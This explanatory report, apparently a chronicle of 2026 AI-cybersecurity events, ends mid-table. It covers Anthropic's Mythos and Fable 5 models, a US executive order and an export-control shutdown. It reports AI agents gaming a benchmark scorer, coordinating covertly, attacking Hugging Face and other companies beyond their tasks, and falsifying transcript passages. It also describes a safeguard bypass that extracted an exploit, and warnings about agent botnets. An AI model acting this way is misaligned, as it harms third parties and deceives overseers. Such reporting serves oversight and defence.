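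In May, Fortune (2026) reported that neither Dimon nor Amodei would say outright whether the alarm had been justified. Amodei called the risks "very real" but argued that computer security might end up better than before. The evidence fits that answer fairly well. Anthropic was right that Mythos was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but it gave outsiders less reason to believe that only Mythos could have found the flaws.

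### A warning without a written record

At the Treasury, two of the country's most senior financial officials warned the bankers but, as far as outsiders know, gave them nothing in writing. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argued that this could cause trouble in court. He made the argument in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

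Suppose a bank's chief executive returns from the meeting and tells the security department to install patches faster, but nobody writes anything down. In November, thieves get in through a flaw the bank has left unpatched for six weeks. Shareholders sue the directors, arguing that Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the bank to hurry. The bank replies that the meeting was a general conversation and quotes Bessent's remark that the press had overdramatized it. Neither side can produce an official account of what he said at the meeting.

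Shah identified three areas of law in which this would matter. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must make a good-faith effort to monitor the most serious risks and respond to warning signs, and can be personally liable if they persistently fail to do so. No court has decided whether a private warning from a Treasury secretary is such a sign. Since 2023 public companies have also had to tell investors about cybersecurity risks important enough to affect investment decisions, and company lawyers cannot easily judge whether a disclosure is adequate without knowing what the chief executive heard. Finally, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose security is unreasonable given the information they have, and a warning adds to that information. This point is the weakest of the three for these companies because the FTC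 has no authority over banks themselves, though banking regulators enforce the same ban on unfair practices.

Shah proposed that the Treasury, the banking regulators and CISA issue joint guidance for such meetings. It would have four parts:

1. The agencies would describe in advance what justifies a meeting, such as a credible finding that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws.
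2. They would specify who must attend, including the heads of the most important banks and of major energy and healthcare organizations.
3. They would send those who attended a confidential written summary within a fixed time.
4. Each organization would pass the summary to the board committee responsible for risk and record what it decided to do.

Officials have good reasons to avoid written records, because the other side in a lawsuit may obtain them and people may treat them as precedents. Shah answered that the banks' lawyers were already writing their own accounts of the meeting, which the agencies could not see or correct. This is a persuasive argument for the summary. The duties on those who attend are harder to justify, because officials who know that every warning creates legal obligations may warn fewer companies or wait until they are more certain.

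Shah also wrote that the meeting produced no public statement. Hassett and Bessent both discussed the meeting publicly within a week, but one stressed its urgency and the other said it was not really an alarm. Their disagreement is a good reason for a written summary.

### The Five Eyes warning and the backlog of flaws

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning to business leaders. By then the most capable models were becoming available outside Glasswing. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. The White House set out its new policy on such models the same month in Executive Order 14409.

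The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that leading AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. They named no company or model, but CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* connected the warning to Mythos. The headline went further than the agencies, which did not predict that AI would defeat existing defences within months. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence for their forecast.

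The six officials who signed the advice told organizations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install patches sooner, replace software that its makers no longer supported, limit who could reach important systems and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. One of them, Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, had told Congress in April that his agency had fewer resources than he would like.

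The advice to patch faster addressed a problem that Glasswing had made worse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Confirming that each flaw was real, reporting it to the right people, and writing and testing a patch had replaced finding flaws as the slow part of the work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would admit about 150 more organizations, which was likely to add to the backlog of unpatched flaws. Maintainers who receive many reports at once cannot fix everything immediately, and another model might find the flaws that remain.

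Anthropic kept the restrictions after the first alarm had passed. On 6 October it moved Glasswing's members into a permanent programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply, and those who qualify can use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer of the filters that block requests about hacking.

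## The June 2026 executive order and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let the government test models like Mythos before their release. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand and signed a milder order on 2 June. Ten days later his administration used a different law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models so tightly that the company switched them off for everyone.

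### Ninety days become thirty

The May draft arose from the alarm over Mythos, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording and had briefed the leading AI companies on it. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a period of at least 90 days and said participating companies would also have to give critical infrastructure operators early access.

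Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he decided after speaking with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Politico reported, according to SiliconANGLE, that all three opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

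Even for a voluntary test, 90 days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released its successor 63 days later. If a company accepted the full review, its model might be out of date by the time it went on sale, but declining might make the company look reckless. The longer period would also have left more time to fix flaws before attackers could use the same model.

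### What the order set up

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which deals mainly with hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified *benchmark*, a standard set of tests, for the hacking abilities of AI models and to choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access.

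The order counts the review period back from the day the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. Press reports usually described the period as a month before public release, which may come much later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so a full review would have begun on 8 March, at about the time the company started warning officials about the model.

A test of hacking ability is a better guide to a model's danger than the computing power used to train it, which was the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. But the new threshold is secret, so developers cannot plan around it and have to ask the government whether their models exceed it. The choice of the NSA as judge also revived an argument from the 1980s, when Congress took responsibility for securing civilian government computers away from the agency after about three years. The NSA knows a great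 deal about attacking computers, but it also uses software flaws to spy, so it may not always want the public to know which flaws a model can find.

One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes the government to require a licence to develop or release a model. The clause limits only what officials can do under the order, so other laws that let the government require a licence, including export law, stayed in force.

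The order also addressed the backlog of software flaws that Project Glasswing had made worse. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should come first. If five banks each used an AI model to examine the same free program and found the same flaw, the program's volunteer maintainer would get five reports in different forms, perhaps all marked urgent. A clearinghouse could send one confirmed report with a priority. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the White House announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

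CISA also had 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This was sensible, because the British tests of Mythos suggested that small, poorly defended networks were most at risk. But the order provided no new money, and CISA was already short of staff.

### A framework that outsiders have not seen

The framework for the voluntary reviews was due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready on time but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta,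 Nvidia and Microsoft also attended, as did several smaller firms.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). This was a change for Meta, which the White House was still urging to submit models in late June, when OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The government has not published the names of the members or the trusted partners. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

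Outsiders have learned what they know from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff may have only limited use of it.

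The framework apparently leaves out *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some of the companies that make them might welcome the exemption, while others fear that customers will prefer products the government has approved. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, which makes testing before release more important. A voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese open-weight models, but it could have covered American ones.

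Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered or how officials judged them. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work and had co-sponsored a bill to that effect.

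There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which abilities officials fear most. It is much harder to justify keeping the companies' names or the confidentiality rules secret. Administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

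On 29 September Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised to set internal controls on risk, have an outside auditor check them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. According to the accord's text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

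Officials met the companies again on 3 December. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoting a White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), reported that the companies were to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* is the fullest account of what followed:

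| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about a report by its researchers on a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies also call senior officials |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
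| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. Its other models stayed available.

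Many customers would have had the same difficulty. A company in Ohio might have a Canadian contractor whose programming tool sends questions to Fable 5 even though the contractor never chose the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such hidden connections. Its note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the letter as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

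The order also affected people not suspected of any wrongdoing. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff now needed a licence as foreign nationals. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned bypassing safeguards on Fable 5. Neither model was available to help businesses when the Five Eyes agencies told them on 22 June to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months.

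### Competing accounts of the bypass

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Everyone involved seems to accept this, but they disagreed about how dangerous the findings were and how Anthropic had behaved when officials called.

Sacks, who had left the White House, made the government's case in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account. Sacks said a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls as a reluctant last resort when it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack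 of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had reportedly opposed an order that asked companies to submit models voluntarily.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything in the report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, listed Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among the models that found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside help, and nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

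Katie Moussouris, who had helped to narrow the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the model had done what defenders need every AI model to do. However, she got the report from Anthropic and spoke at the height of the dispute. More than 80 security executives and specialists also signed an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

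Anthropic has the stronger argument about the danger. Its claim about weaker models is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could test it. If Kimi could produce the same results, a foreign attacker did not need Fable 5, and an American export order could not block access to Kimi. But Anthropic's accounts were not entirely consistent. In its first statement it mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known flaws, while its 30 June version included the exploit. Its tests also covered what Amazon's researchers had done, but officials may have worried about what a more determined person could do with the same technique, since Fable 5, unlike Haiku, had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards.

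Whether Anthropic "refused" is harder to judge. Both sides agree that the models stayed available until the letter came. The Anthropic source said the 1 p.m. caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, and the company said the letter contained none either. Officials described hours of discussion before that call, in which they presumably said something about the problem. The improved safeguard took about two weeks to prepare, and nobody could have built it in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was asking for a withdrawal, which Anthropic did not agree to.

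Amazon's role puzzled many people because the company invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the motives even harder to judge. Rozenshtein noted that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That would be a reason to watch Mythos 5 closely, but it does not explain why a bypass that gave no more than GPT-5.5 already offered led to a shutdown within a day.

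### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department usually changes export rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, as it did with hacking tools in 2015. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

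Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers found several weaknesses in it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied partly on a military intelligence rule that applies to a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and it did not explain how a foreign intelligence service might use the models. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits the situation better but still applies only to exports.

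When a student in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct an essay, the request goes to Anthropic's computers and text comes back. The model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, stay on those computers. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and the department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

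The department's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, then perhaps giving answers amounts to handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with the older example of *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

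Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another justification, that an answer containing information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. This is a more natural reading of the rules, but it would justify banning only dangerous answers, not help with essays. To defend a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

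Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, and strongest for foreign employees who could handle the model's weights. But banning those employees might have kept some of the people best able to fix the bypass from working on it. Gizmodo reported harsher criticism from Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict ordinary use at all.

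Anthropic complied anyway, as almost any company would when the penalties for violating export law include prison. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. It relied partly on a legal protection for "informational materials", which stops some sanctions from blocking books and films. The government withdrew the controls a week later, leaving a court much less reason to decide the case.

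The R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where there is a physical object to track. The argument fits PGP, which anyone could copy onto a disk. It fits Fable 5 less well, because every user depended on computers that Anthropic controlled, and the company cut off all users within five hours of the letter. The government could easily stop all access but had no practical way to stop it for foreigners alone.

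### Getting the models back

The government first restored access for a set of American organizations, which could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who these users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

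Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a type of filter it had also used on Opus 4. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the shutdown looks even less necessary, but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

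The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, including ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic's filters have always had a *safety margin*, which means they block some requests that are probably innocent to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Fable 5's margin was already the company's largest, and users had complained about it. A programmer who asks why a login page crashes when someone types a very long password may want to fix the page or break into it. If the classifier blocks the question, Fable 5 notifies the programmer and passes the question to the weaker Opus 4.8.

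Anthropic gave no figure for how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can say whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. If the company is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the known benefit is small, and Fable 5 became less useful to honest programmers mainly so that the government would let it return.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would provide early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help the testers.
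- It would report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, share its fixes for testing and take part in the new clearinghouse.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
- It would work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for testing and security.

Some of Anthropic's promises continued almost two years of work with the government, and most resembled what the executive order asked companies to do voluntarily. But Anthropic made them just after losing its best products for more than two weeks, and other developers had been watching. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google let the government see a cybersecurity model before announcing it on 21 July. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," a person familiar with the matter had told Axios on the weekend of the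 shutdown. An administration official came close to agreeing, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside tests found unacceptable risks. He wanted a law with clear standards and protection against political favouritism, but the June letter contained neither.

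### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. *Breadth* is how many kinds of attack it helps with. *Ease of weaponization* is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack. *Discoverability* is how easily other people can obtain the technique.

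The June proposal attached no numbers to these criteria. The table applies them to the reported bypass with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The scores are the author's own, based mostly on Anthropic's description of the evidence:

| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | 1 |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but all from one kind of task, and only one exploit | 1 |
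| Ease of weaponization | The answers were easy to get, but an attack with minor flaws would still take skill | 2 |
| Discoverability | Simple enough for Amazon to report two days after release, but not yet widely known | 2 |

The scores add up to 6 out of a possible 12, which looks moderately serious, but their product is 4 out of a possible 81, which looks trivial. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a trick that gives attackers nothing new does little harm however easy it is to find. If Sacks was right that the bypass helped make a cyber weapon work, the capability gain score rises to 3 and the product to 12. Most of the June dispute was about that one score, which testers could have checked by giving the same task to weaker models before anyone sent a letter.

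The scale is flawed because it measures capability gain against existing tools. The same jailbreak therefore scores lower each time ordinary models improve, even though attackers can do just as much damage with it. Developers also have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own products low scores, which is an argument for letting CAISI or AISI do the scoring.

Anthropic planned to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple a power grid or a banking system, it promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report new bypasses, and was forming a team to watch for reports around the clock. The proposal did not set a score at which a government should order a company to withdraw a model.

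## Break-ins by AI agents and the rise in attacks, July to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, officials worried about what people might do with a model like Mythos. In July, they learned that AI agents had broken into a real company without being told to. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Criminals and spies also used agents more that autumn, so by December governments had evidence of harm as well as test results and warnings.

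### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety organization examine the records on its premises for six days.

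OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. From 8 July it ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw to retrieve hidden text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

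Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended, because the flaw they involved could not be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they divided the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, though an early report in The Decoder gave their motive as stealing the solutions. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer by the intended method, and hundreds of them attacked a real company to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

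The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. Most of the safeguards that developers had discussed before July were meant to stop users with bad intentions, and no such user was involved in this case.

METR's account has some weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said nearly all of the cuts made no difference to its conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about the text. Even so, outsiders had far more information than they did after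 Anthropic's espionage report in 2025.

### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests two days later, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. More announcements followed over the next two months:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI models | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face |
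| 30 July | Claude models | Three incidents, in which models reached a company's live database, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and scanned about 9,000 targets |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | Unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AISI |
| 5 August | A Meta model | Hacked another company |
| 9 September | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system in January |
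| September | Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express |

The first explanation for the break-ins was usually human error. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a mistake by Meta's testing partner gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes all four of the company's own cases to a similar mistake by a single outside partner. In its tests, the partner wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

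Human error is only part of the explanation, because a model that discovers a real company's database could still stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the AISI test, the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection cannot have been the cause.

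The run of announcements made the problem look newer than it was. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's case as the third in recent weeks, and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) described models as "going rogue". But Anthropic's oldest case dates from January, three months before the alarm over Mythos. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed that case, and it was found only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reported break-ins therefore rose suddenly partly because more companies were looking for them. METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst, which would make it easier to tell a real increase from a more thorough search.

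According to Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that developers could not reliably keep models inside a test than that models had become brilliant hackers. The Morris worm involved a similar loss of control in 1988.

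### Could agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could build a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers under common control) capable of "taking over the entire internet".

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports objections from several security specialists. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called Amodei's botnet warning "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would spread, survive on the internet or escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but thought people were using them as an excuse to argue about the end of the world. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, listed ordinary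 remedies, such as monitoring agents, limiting what they may do and watching for unusual behaviour. These remedies reduce speed and capability somewhat, as security measures generally do.

Matt Tait, who once worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, responded to the fear that a model might copy itself to thousands of computers and become impossible to switch off. He said there was "zero chance" of this with Anthropic's best models, because they run only on what are in effect supercomputers.

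Ciaran Martin is right that Amodei left out the difficult steps, and a forecast with a deadline should include them. Tait's argument is sound for ordinary home and office computers, but it doesn't address the question that Hugging Face raised. OpenAI's agents attacked from computers that OpenAI was paying for, so they did not have to copy their model anywhere. A developer can shut such agents down, but only after someone notices what they are doing.

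### The attackers catch up

For most of the year, AI had a more visible effect on patches than on attacks. Software makers released fixes at record rates after the Five Eyes warning in June, but on 22 September Alexander Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. David Chismon of the NCSC expected one, arguing that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, whose automated systems were not yet reliable enough to trust.

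On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blamed old weaknesses that organizations had tolerated and attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. He said Britain had "got away with tech on the cheap" for decades (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In its review, the agency said AI-powered malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws developers were discovering.

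Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attackers were using agent software that security companies had written to test their customers' networks. They ran it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission. These tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little. They also generate a lot of activity, so anyone monitoring the network can easily detect them.

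The two November statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws. The agency found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new. An agent that tries every way in will find a weakness left open since 2019, so it doesn't need a zero-day.

Figures from Japan suggest how steep the rise may have been. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them. Reports can also rise for other reasons, since one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports.

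On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). By then, British, Japanese and American authorities had all described a rise in attacks or a new campaign beginning in September or October. They relied on different kinds of evidence, so their agreement on timing makes it more likely that the change was real.

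### PHP and the 1.4 per cent

On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to use the flaws before millions of sites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

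By 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, which shows that the danger was real for administrators who took no action. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. Five days is too short to prove that the fear was exaggerated, and the emergency measures may have worked. As with SATAN in 1995, the warnings probably persuaded many administrators to act.

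VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted more than 100,000 recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

Attackers still ignore nearly all flaws, and people who think the alarm is overdone can cite this figure to show it. But even if the percentage stays steady, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of 50,000 flaws, defenders have 700 dangerous ones to deal with. At 100,000 flaws they have 1,400, and they can't know in advance which ones. The percentage also counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, and it leaves out weaknesses such as stolen passwords, which the agents used a great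 deal.

The NCSC believed that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, which supports the specialists who think known methods are enough. But many organizations have never applied those methods properly. A small hospital with one technician, for example, has known for years that it should patch quickly and remove old accounts. It could get away with doing this slowly while most attackers had limited time, but cheap AI agents can spend far more time on attacks.

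### Zero Energy

A British test published on 1 December made it harder to argue that good security practice also protects against the best models. In April AISI had been unable to say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network. It then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network has stronger defences than the earlier one and that nobody deliberately planted a way in.

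Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
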